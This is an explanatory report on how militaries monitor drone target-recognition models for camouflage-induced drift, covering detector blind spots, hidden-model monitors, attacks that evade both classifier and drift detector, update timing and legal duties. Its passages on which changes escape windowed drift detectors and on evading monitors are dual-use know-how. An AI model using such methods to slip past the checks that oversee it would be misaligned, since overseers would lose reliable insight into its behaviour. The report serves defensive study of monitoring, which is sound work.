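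Even with perfect labels, CUSUM can fail when the model updates itself. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) attached CUSUM to a classifier that learns continuously from its mistakes. With the alarm threshold λ at 25, CUSUM missed only 8% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points, but 96% of those that raised it by 50 points. The larger change made the classifier adapt faster, so the errors stopped before CUSUM's running total reached 25. With λ at 8, CUSUM caught most changes above 15 points, but it raised far too many false alarms once the data contained ordinary noise.

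A monitor that fails because the model has already recovered could still be a problem for an army, whose analysts would not learn that the enemy had changed its methods. However, the experiments assume that every correct label arrives before the next prediction, which is far from realistic for a unit watching roads behind enemy lines.

### Fewer vehicles or better hidden ones?

Even when a monitor raises an alert, the cause may be unclear. If the detection count falls from 45 to 33, the enemy may have repainted 20 of its 50 vehicles, or it may have withdrawn 13 of them, since 90% recall on the remaining 37 also gives about 33 detections. A commander would want to respond very differently in the two cases. A baseline recorded in an earlier month can't distinguish them, because the number of vehicles on the road may have changed since then.

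Businesses that run models have a milder version of this problem. The practitioners in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) detected shifts easily but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless changes. They relied on colleagues who knew, for instance, that a marketing campaign had begun. An army can ask its own units about their movements, but it has to learn about the enemy's through reconnaissance, which is the task the model is used for.

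Some newer monitors are designed to respond only to harmful shifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes one that tracks disagreement among plausible versions of a model. It treats a shift as harmful if versions that agreed on the old data disagree on the new data. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method raises few false alarms and reliably catches harmful shifts. Tests on images and medical data support this, though detection rates varied noticeably between runs. Decoys would be difficult for this method to detect, since all the versions may confidently classify a good copy of a launcher as a real one.

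When the correct label changes but the images stay the same, no statistic computed from the images can detect the shift. For example, a private car that starts carrying army petrol may look the same as before. Solozobov tested this kind of shift on about 590,000 payment transactions. A combination of monitors caught every injected shift that changed the inputs but, as theory predicts, none that changed only which transactions were fraudulent.

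### Blind spots in drift detectors

More data would in principle solve dilution, but Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that some changes escape common detectors however much data there is.

Most drift detectors compare two windows of time, such as the past week and a reference week. The proof assumes ideal conditions. Data are unlimited, so there is no sampling error, and the distance between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. The detector raises an alert if any pair of windows it compares differs at all. But it pools the data within each window, so it compares averages. Suppose a share f(t) of the data at time t comes from a distribution P and the rest comes from another distribution Q. The detector misses the change if and only if the average of f is the same in both windows of every pair.

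What this allows depends on how the detector chooses its baseline:

| Baseline | Changes that escape an ideal detector |
|---|---|
| The window just before the current one, of equal length | Any pattern that repeats once per window length |
| A fixed reference period | A pattern that repeats once per window length and has the same average as the reference period |
| All data so far | Any change during the initial reference period, followed by a constant mix equal to its average |

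A monitor that compares each seven days of data with the previous seven can miss a weekly pattern. If an army moves trucks under camouflage nets only on Tuesdays, both windows contain exactly one such day, so the model could fail every Tuesday without triggering an alert. The pattern would have to be in place when monitoring begins, because otherwise the first such Tuesday would appear in only one of the two windows.

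Experiments on artificial data closely matched the theory. Hinder and colleagues generated streams of 1,000 points and ran an MMD test on windows of 100. On a stream with a repeating pattern, the test missed the drift with both a sliding baseline and a fixed baseline of 100 points. In most of the 500 runs, the smallest p-value was between 0.27 and 0.63, far too high to trigger an alert. The p-values fell to zero with a fixed baseline of 150 points, which, unlike the 100-point baseline, did not cover a whole number of cycles.

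To exploit this, an enemy would need to know the window length, and Hinder and colleagues add that the hidden patterns may be numerically unstable. But windows of a day or a week are easy to guess, and there is a good reason to choose them. In a study of leaks in water pipes, the researchers used a one-week window so that the detector would ignore the weekly rhythm of water use. A military unit might do the same to avoid an alert every weekend, but its detector would then also ignore anything the enemy does once a week.

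The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, when applied to one feature at a time, also does not detect changes in how features combine. Suppose half of an army's trucks are dark and stand on pale fields, and the other half are pale and stand in dark woods. If the army swaps the two groups, vehicle brightness and background brightness each keep the same distribution, but every truck now matches its surroundings.

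Running several detectors with different windows can narrow these blind spots, because a change then has to escape all of them. Hinder and colleagues also report that detectors that look for change inside a single window do not have this problem. Dilution is probably the more serious obstacle for a military stream, because an enemy benefits from it without knowing anything about the monitor.

### A monitor with a hidden model

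Sethi and Kantardzic designed a monitor for adversarial drift, in which the change depends on the deployed model. It ranks the features by how informative they are and assigns them alternately to two models. The first makes the predictions, and an attacker can learn about it by testing samples, while the second stays hidden. An attacker who learns to fool the first will probably change only some of the features that the hidden model uses, so the two models begin to disagree. The monitor tracks the rate of disagreement and raises an alert when it moves more than three standard deviations from its value in the training data.

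Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on four datasets: artificial points, mouse movements by people and bots, real and fraudulent web pages, and handwritten zeros and eights. They simulated an attacker who probes the model, then submits samples that it accepts with high confidence. In the longer test, the attacker did this five times, starting again whenever the defender retrained. For comparison, they ran a model with no monitoring, one that received every correct label immediately, and MD3, their own earlier monitor, which counts samples near the model's decision boundary. The table shows average accuracy over the whole stream.

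| Data | No monitoring | MD3 | Hidden model | Every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 55.1% | 54.9% | 90.5% | 94.8% |
| Mouse movements | 54.8% | 54.9% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Web pages | 50.7% | 62.4% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Digits | 52.9% | 73.0% | 93.5% | 95.0% |

The hidden-model version in the table reassigns the features after each attack. It detected all five attacks on every data set and needed labels for only 5% of the samples. A version that kept the same features hidden throughout was slightly less accurate and raised one or two false alarms on three of the data sets, but it gave the attacker less chance to learn about the hidden features over time. MD3 detected two attacks on the web page data, two on the digit data, and none on the other data sets.

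The comparison is somewhat unfair to MD3, because the simulated attacker deliberately avoided samples near the boundary, the region MD3 monitors, but knew nothing about the hidden model. Still, both monitors used the same three-standard-deviation rule, and the one with the better statistic worked, so a fixed alert level isn't always the weakness.

Disagreement between models also helps decide which samples to label. In a stream of artificial data with 5% malicious samples, the researchers could label 25 samples after an alert. Random selection found about one malicious sample. Choosing half of the 25 from cases where the models disagreed found about 12, and raised the stream's F1 score from 0.66 to 0.84. That is encouraging for rare targets, although vehicles are even rarer in the drone video example, where they appear in only 0.5% of crops.

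The design needs features that split into two sets, each sufficient for accurate prediction. Such a split is easy to find for web pages but harder for a truck eight pixels long. The design also assumes that an attacker changes mostly the features that the visible model relies on. A net over a truck alters its outline, colour and texture together, so both models might miss the truck and still agree.

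More recent research studies attackers who try to evade the classifier and the monitor together. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, assume that the defender's analysts can inspect only a fixed number of the most unusual samples. They found that bigger changes usually fool the classifier more often but can also make a sample unusual enough for one type of drift detector to flag. This was not always true of another type of detector. Zebra stripes on a truck may involve the same trade-off, since a pattern that lowers the model's score can be easy for an anomaly detector to spot.

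### What better monitoring costs

One easy improvement is to track subgroups, such as the 45 detections among the 10,000 crops in the example. Six of those detections are now repainted vehicles. If repainting moves the feature by two standard deviations, the subgroup's mean moves by 0.27, against a daily standard error of 0.15. The expected change then reaches three standard errors in about three days instead of 56. It might take longer in practice, because the six vehicles that the model still reports are probably those whose appearance changed least.

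A unit can also divide its data by road, hour or sensor. In four of the seven sessions in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, practitioners tracked groups separately for similar reasons. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) simulated shifts that affected only a subgroup, and its specialised tests detected them considerably more often than MMD did. Small groups provide little data, so *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) has the user set a minimum group size in advance. More groups also produce more false alerts. With 100 independent groups and alerts at three standard deviations, a false alert occurs about every four days instead of once a year. If the groups depend on the model's labels, a truck that the model labels as background is missing from the truck group.

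Comparing sensors can separate errors that cancel out in the total count. Suppose a thermal detector finds 80% of vehicles regardless of paint, and its misses are independent of the visible-light detector's. Before the repainting, four vehicles a day appear only in the thermal results, and afterwards about 14 do. Objects that only the visible-light detector reports rise from nine a day to about 19, because they now include 12 unheated decoys. With random daily variation, alert levels set three standard deviations above the earlier averages would be 10 and 18, so both counts would typically exceed them on the first day.

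This comparison requires a second camera on each drone and software that matches objects between the two images. Yatbaz and colleagues note that in cars, extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth their cost, and small attack drones have even less room for them. The comparison also fails if the enemy combines paint with thermal covers and puts heaters in its decoys.

A second model on the same camera is cheaper. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare a detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and reject images in which the two don't match. On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people, and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. They then applied the same fixed threshold to drawings, paintings, tattoos and other unusual images. In the images that the monitor accepted,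 the detector found only 34.2% of people on average, although it found 71.4% in photographs taken in bad weather. These figures leave out people in the rejected images, which someone would still have to check. Two models trained on similar pictures may well share a weakness that an enemy could exploit.

Auditing means having people check a random sample of the image crops in which the model reported nothing. It is the most direct way to find misses, but misses are rare. After the repainting, 17 of the 9,955 rejected crops contain missed vehicles. An analyst who checks 500 crops a day finds about six in a week, compared with fewer than two in a week before the change. Six in an ordinary week would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the audit would give a useful warning. At three seconds per crop, it would take perhaps half an hour a day, but the work grows with the number of video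 streams, and there may be thousands. The analyst will also overlook a truck under a good camouflage net, and won't find decoys unless the audit includes some of the crops that the model accepted.

A unit can create its own ground truth by parking a few vehicles as test targets where its drones fly and recording their positions. It then checks how often the model reports them. About 17 independent passes give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in recall from the usual 90% to 66%. During the test, the vehicles and crews are unavailable for other work, and the enemy may attack them. The vehicles also have to be on the unit's own side of the front, where the terrain and the height of the drones may differ from those on the enemy's side.

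*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* offers a digital alternative. It applies known changes such as blur and fog to labelled images, measures how the detector's errors change, and trains a monitor to estimate current error rates from unlabelled images. This puts no vehicles at risk, but it covers only the changes its developers thought to include.

Test targets in ordinary paint would not reveal that the enemy has repainted its trucks, but they would help identify the cause of an alert. If the model still finds 90% of the test vehicles while the two sensors increasingly disagree about enemy vehicles, the weather and the cameras are unlikely to be responsible.

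## Can updating the model keep pace with the enemy?

Updating the model can sometimes keep pace with the enemy, but only if an update takes much less time than the enemy needs to change its vehicles again. The US Navy reports that it has cut its update time from six months to under a week, and US Central Command has sought tools that build a custom model in seven days or less. A crew can probably paint a truck in an afternoon, although an army needs far longer to repaint a fleet. Ukraine's defence technology programme says it adapts continuously but gives no update time. Training on many kinds of disguise in advance, or adding a second sensor, makes a model less dependent on quick updates.

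### From the first painted truck to a new model

If trucks with an unfamiliar pattern appear on a supply road, someone first has to notice them. An automated monitor may raise an alert, or a person may spot a truck in the video if the pattern is as conspicuous as zebra stripes. The model's owner then needs examples of the pattern for retraining. Todd Humphreys told RFE/RL that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of vehicles with dazzle paint.

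If drones film 20 painted trucks a day and each truck yields ten frames different enough to be useful, collecting 2,000 images takes ten days. At 30 seconds an image, labelling them takes about 17 hours of work, so five people can finish in half a day. Training may take only hours if developers adjust the existing network instead of starting again. Collecting the images is then the longest step, and faster computers don't shorten it. If the enemy paints only a few trucks and drones film four a day, collection takes 50 days.

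Humphreys may be too pessimistic about the number of real images needed, because synthetic camouflage like that of Stein and colleagues can replace some of them. Shelby Pierson writes in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that recent large networks trained on broad collections of images also need fewer hand-made labels. She was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government.

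Developers then have to check that the new version finds the painted trucks and still finds everything else. If recall on a class was 90% before the update, they need about 320 labelled examples of that class for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 85%. Twenty classes would need about 6,400. Developers can prepare this test set in advance and reuse it, but it has to be kept up to date.

Finally, someone approves the new version and distributes it. Replacing a model on a central server is one operation, but thousands of drones in storage each need the new file.

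Pierson thinks the main obstacles are institutional. Security classification rules routinely keep developers from getting the images they need for retraining, and models used for targeting need validation across sensors and conditions. Approval processes then freeze the model in the version that passed. She wants the original approval to cover later retraining and updates, along with continuous monitoring. In her paper, she argues for faster adoption and gives no measurements of how long any of these steps take.

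### Reported update times

The clearest figures come from Project AMMO, a US Navy effort to update the models that underwater drones use to find mines in sonar data. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the time needed to deploy a new model had fallen from six months to less than a week. Part of the gain came from sending models to the drones when they surfaced, so crews no longer had to lift the drones out of the sea. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* describes a 97% reduction at an exercise in autumn 2023, which would cut six months to five or six days.

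Those reports don't make clear whether the update time included collecting and labelling new sonar images, and they give no recall before or after an update. Much of the shift was also natural, since a mine on sand looks different from one among rocks, though an officer quoted by Verdict said the Navy trained the new models against "an expanded threat environment". Mines that have already been laid are also harder for an enemy to alter than a truck, which it can repaint every time the truck returns to its depot. The work continued with a $16.5 million award and a wider scope, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025).

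Central Command's Desert Sentry more directly targeted the problem of enemies who change their appearance. Defense Daily's *CENTCOM, CDAO Want Easier Way To Use Computer Vision With Imagery And Video Collection* reported that its solicitation of 31 May 2024 sought ways to update models as fast as the threat changed. Michael Foster, the command's chief data officer, told DefenseScoop that users normally sent a request to machine-learning developers and then waited for a result. He wanted analysts and operators to do the whole job themselves in seven days or less. Schuyler Moore used the bomber tyres to explain the urgency, because soldiers can lay tyres on a wing much faster than developers can train a model.

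Nearly 20 months later, on 22 January 2026, the American defence company Raft announced that it had won a Desert Sentry contract after a five-day contest the previous autumn (Raft, 2026). Raft says its software lets people without a data science background train and deploy models, and refresh them "in days". Defence Blog's *U.S. military adopts Raft system for battlefield computer vision tasks* reports that operators learned the software and then created new models during the contest, which would mean each model took less than five days to build.

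That is encouraging for the seven-day goal, but the account comes from the company. A contest can also supply images that a unit in the field would have to find. Raft gives no recall or precision for the models, and the contract's value and the number of systems are undisclosed. Foster had described the tools as a "gap filler" for urgent needs, so a quickly built model could be useful even if it was less accurate than one that took longer to build.

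Ukraine has good conditions for fast updates. *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* (UNITED24 Media, October 2026) reports that the armed forces add new training data every day and that developers get feedback directly from soldiers. It also describes the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure place to train and test military models on realistic data. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company Enabled Intelligence would train models on 500,000 hours of video from the war.

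But adding data every day doesn't mean replacing the model every day. Brave1's statement to RFE/RL that Ukraine is "continuously adapting" could mean a new model every night or one every three months. The important delay is between a pattern's first appearance and drones carrying a model that recognises it, and no Ukrainian source has published that figure.

### Average recall in a painting contest

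Suppose a model normally finds 90% of the enemy's trucks, and a new paint pattern cuts this to 50%. An update that takes U days restores recall to 90%. If the enemy introduces a new pattern every T days, average recall is

0.9 − 0.4 × U/T

as long as U is less than T. With a new pattern every 30 days and a seven-day update, the model spends seven days at 50% and 23 days at 90%, for an average of about 81%. With a new pattern every seven days, each update arrives just as the enemy drops the pattern it was for, and recall stays at 50%.

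| Update time | New pattern every 30 days | Every 14 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 87% | 84% | 79% |
| 7 days | 81% | 70% | 50% |
| 21 days | 62% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 21-day row could represent a seven-day update followed by a two-week wait for approval. If the enemy changes patterns monthly, that wait lowers average recall by 19 points.

The example favors the enemy by assuming that every truck is repainted on the same day. Suppose the enemy needs 20 days to repaint the fleet, at a steady rate. When the update arrives on day seven, only 35% of the trucks have the new pattern, and average recall over the 30 days is about 88%. Fewer repainted trucks also mean fewer training images, so the update might take longer. Even so, it is misleading to compare the update with the afternoon it takes to paint a single truck, because the enemy has to paint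 each vehicle separately and one new model can serve every drone.

The example assumes that updates work perfectly, which favors the model's owner. If an update restored recall to only 75%, average recall with monthly patterns would be 69%. The example also assumes that every new pattern is equally harmful. A model that has learned ten paint schemes might perform better on the eleventh, or the enemy might run out of schemes that both confuse the model and suit the terrain.

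### When retraining settles down

The race would end if each round of retraining provoked a smaller response from the enemy than the last. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when this happens. The paper calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

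In their notation, θ is the model's parameters and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using that model. Retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous version produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a data point z. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its deployment produces gives back the same model.

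A very crude model might predict that every enemy truck has brightness θ, on a scale from 0 to 255. Retraining sets θ to the trucks' current brightness. The trucks start at 100, but the enemy repaints them away from θ, to 100 − ε(θ − 100), where ε measures how strongly the enemy responds.

| ε | θ after each retraining, starting at 120 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90, 105, 97.5, 101.25 | Settles at 100 |
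| 1 | 80, 120, 80, 120 | Alternates for ever |
| 1.5 | 70, 145, 32.5, 201.25 | Swings grow until the paint is black or white |

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

In the general theorem, ε limits how far the data can move for a given change in the parameters. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning it rises at least as steeply as a parabola on either side of its minimum, and γ measures that steepness. It must also be smooth, and β limits how quickly its slope can change when the parameters or the data change. The brightness example uses squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so retraining settles only if ε is below 1. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, less than 1% of the distance remains after seven rounds.

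*Performative Prediction* also gives counterexamples in which retraining never converges because one of the conditions fails. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, still presents the theorem in the same form and adds that convergence is not guaranteed without all three conditions.

An enemy could break the condition by responding too strongly. In a simulation of loan applicants, Perdomo and colleagues let each person alter features such as the number of credit lines, with changes becoming easier as ε rises. An enemy can repaint its equipment cheaply, so its ε would be large.

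The enemy's response may also be abrupt. An army might keep one pattern while losses are tolerable and abandon it once they pass some limit, so a tiny improvement in the model could lead the army to change the pattern on every truck. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Repeated retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

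Their framework also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. But an enemy learns, and might respond to the same model with nets in the spring and heated decoys in the autumn. The theorem doesn't directly cover neural networks, whose loss isn't convex in their weights.

Even so, retraining against an army may not have to go on forever. If the army hides mainly from human pilots and knows nothing about the model, its camouflage barely depends on θ, so ε is close to zero. One or two updates may then be enough until the army changes its paint for some other reason. It is not known which case applies in Ukraine, because estimating ε would require records of both the model's versions and the trucks' appearance.

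Choosing the model at random could help with the endless alternation. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo that certain standard learning methods lead to a nearly stable mixture of models, however the data change in response to the models used. A unit would pick one model from the mixture at random for each flight, and no single replacement would do noticeably better on the data that the mixture produces.

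But a stable model can still perform badly. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, a mixture of predictions at one half and just below it is nearly stable, but it doesn't help predict which outcome will come. Similarly, if the enemy settles on making every army truck look exactly like a civilian lorry, retraining may change nothing because no model can tell them apart.

### Alternatives to chasing each pattern

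Developers can train a model on many nets, colours and patterns before the enemy uses them, which helps most when the enemy changes patterns quickly. Suppose this training lowers recall on ordinary trucks from 90% to 85% but raises recall on an unfamiliar pattern from 50% to 70%. With seven-day updates and a new pattern every 30 days, average recall is about 81% with or without the training. With a new pattern every seven days, the training raises average recall from 50% to 70%.

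The loss of performance on ordinary images varies. Stein and colleagues' best mixture of synthetic camouflage did not reduce performance on uncamouflaged vehicles, while the network that Ehrenberg and colleagues trained to resist every possible wrong label lost about 13 points on unaltered images. Training on plausible disguises seems better than training against every conceivable change, but the enemy may still do something developers did not anticipate.

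A second sensor can help from the first day of a new paint pattern. If the visible-light model finds 50% of the repainted trucks and a thermal model independently finds 60%, accepting a report from either one finds 80%. The enemy then needs thermal covers as well as paint, which costs more. However, accepting reports from either model also combines the false alarms of both. Neither sensor can distinguish a white van carrying army petrol from any other white van.

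Human confirmation mainly protects against false reports, such as decoys and civilian vehicles. People also have to watch some of the raw video to find painted trucks that the model misses. Their corrections provide the labelled examples that the next update needs, so an army that removed people from the process to save time could slow its updates.

These methods work best together. Updating the model for each new pattern makes most sense when the enemy's change is distinctive, widespread and expensive to reverse. Training on varied data and adding sensors work better against changes that last a few days, because neither requires anyone to notice the change first.

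### What an update can make worse

A network trained only on new images can become worse at recognising old ones. Liezenga and colleagues' RT-DETR model lost eight points of average precision on images taken from the ground after further training on aerial footage. The usual remedy is to mix old images into each new training set. Without them, an enemy could switch between two patterns, and each update would prepare the model for the pattern the enemy had just stopped using.

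Updates can also endanger civilians. Branka Marijan warned in Modern Ghana that a model trained on stripes may flag company logos or similar patterns on buildings. Geert De Cubber told RFE/RL that developers who train a model on military buses wouldn't want it to apply what it learned to school buses. Broad training carries this risk too, because it deliberately teaches the model to accept more variation.

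Suppose a road carries 20 striped army trucks and 980 civilian vehicles. An update raises recall on the striped trucks from 50% to 90%, so the model finds 18 of them instead of 10. It also raises the false-alarm rate on civilian vehicles from 0.5% to 3%, or from about five vehicles to 29. The update therefore adds eight correct reports and about 24 false ones. It would still pass a test that measured only recall on striped trucks.

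### Who answers for a misled weapon?

If an enemy's countermeasure makes a weapon strike civilians, each side may blame the other. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) examines how the laws of war apply to countermeasures designed specifically to exploit AI. Nets hung to hide from human observers are not in that category, but the general rules on deception still cover such nets.

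Deceiving an enemy's weapon is usually a lawful ruse. The side using the weapon normally remains the attacker, just as it would if the enemy tricked it into bombing the wrong place. It must therefore distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. Kwik argues that the enemy should also have an attacker's duties if it deliberately turns the weapon on someone, or can reasonably foresee that its countermeasure will cause such harm.

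On this view, a pattern that only makes a model miss trucks is generally not an attack. A pattern that makes a weapon fire at random objects might be an attack if used in a crowded town, where the enemy could foresee civilian deaths. No treaty deals specifically with such countermeasures, so this view is a proposal by a scholar, Kwik, who acknowledges that it goes further than the Oslo Manual, an expert restatement of the law.

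Kwik holds that even when the enemy counts as the attacker, the weapon's owner must keep monitoring the weapon and checking that it is reliable enough to use. This duty covers only countermeasures the owner could foresee and identify. Zebra stripes plainly qualify, because photographs of them have been published for months. If an owner then trains its model on stripes and the model begins to flag civilian vans, the owner would find it hard to blame the enemy, because its own update introduced the error.

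The duty to monitor a system may sometimes mean withdrawing it until it works properly again. Kwik points out that an enemy can exploit this by reducing the system's overall accuracy, no matter which errors result, in the hope that the owner loses faith in it and shuts it down.

### What US guidance requires

The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, requires testing to show that these weapons work as intended in realistic conditions, against adaptive adversaries who use practicable countermeasures. It also requires further testing after changes to a weapon, including regression tests to check that an update hasn't damaged critical safety features. It doesn't set a deadline for responding to a new enemy tactic. Software that only marks trucks for an analyst probably falls outside the directive, since it isn't a weapon.

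Testing every update protects against the losses it can cause, but also delays it. Approving the retraining process in advance, as Pierson proposes, is one way to shorten the delay. Automated tests on a fixed set of old targets and civilian objects might take only hours, and the slower human review could be reserved for updates that fail those tests or change the model's purpose.

DARPA has a research programme on the same problem, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness). The programme's page, *SABER*, distinguishes deliberate manipulation by an adversary from natural shifts in data, which have received a lot of attention. It describes the security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown, because researchers have mostly tested attacks in simulation or under well-controlled conditions.

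DARPA's SABER programme is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack autonomous ground and air systems that could be in service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with repeated exercises, so that the team can keep adding new techniques instead of checking each system once. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme focuses on discriminative AI, which includes computer vision, and not on language models. Tampering with the computer that runs a model also counts as a valid attack.

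These are research aims, and they don't oblige a unit that already uses a recognition model to do anything. With proposals due in May 2025, a 24-month programme would run until at least mid-2027. Its exercises could measure how much recall a system loses to a determined opponent, and the same teams could time how long the system's owner takes to restore it. DARPA's published descriptions don't include measuring recovery time among the programme's goals.
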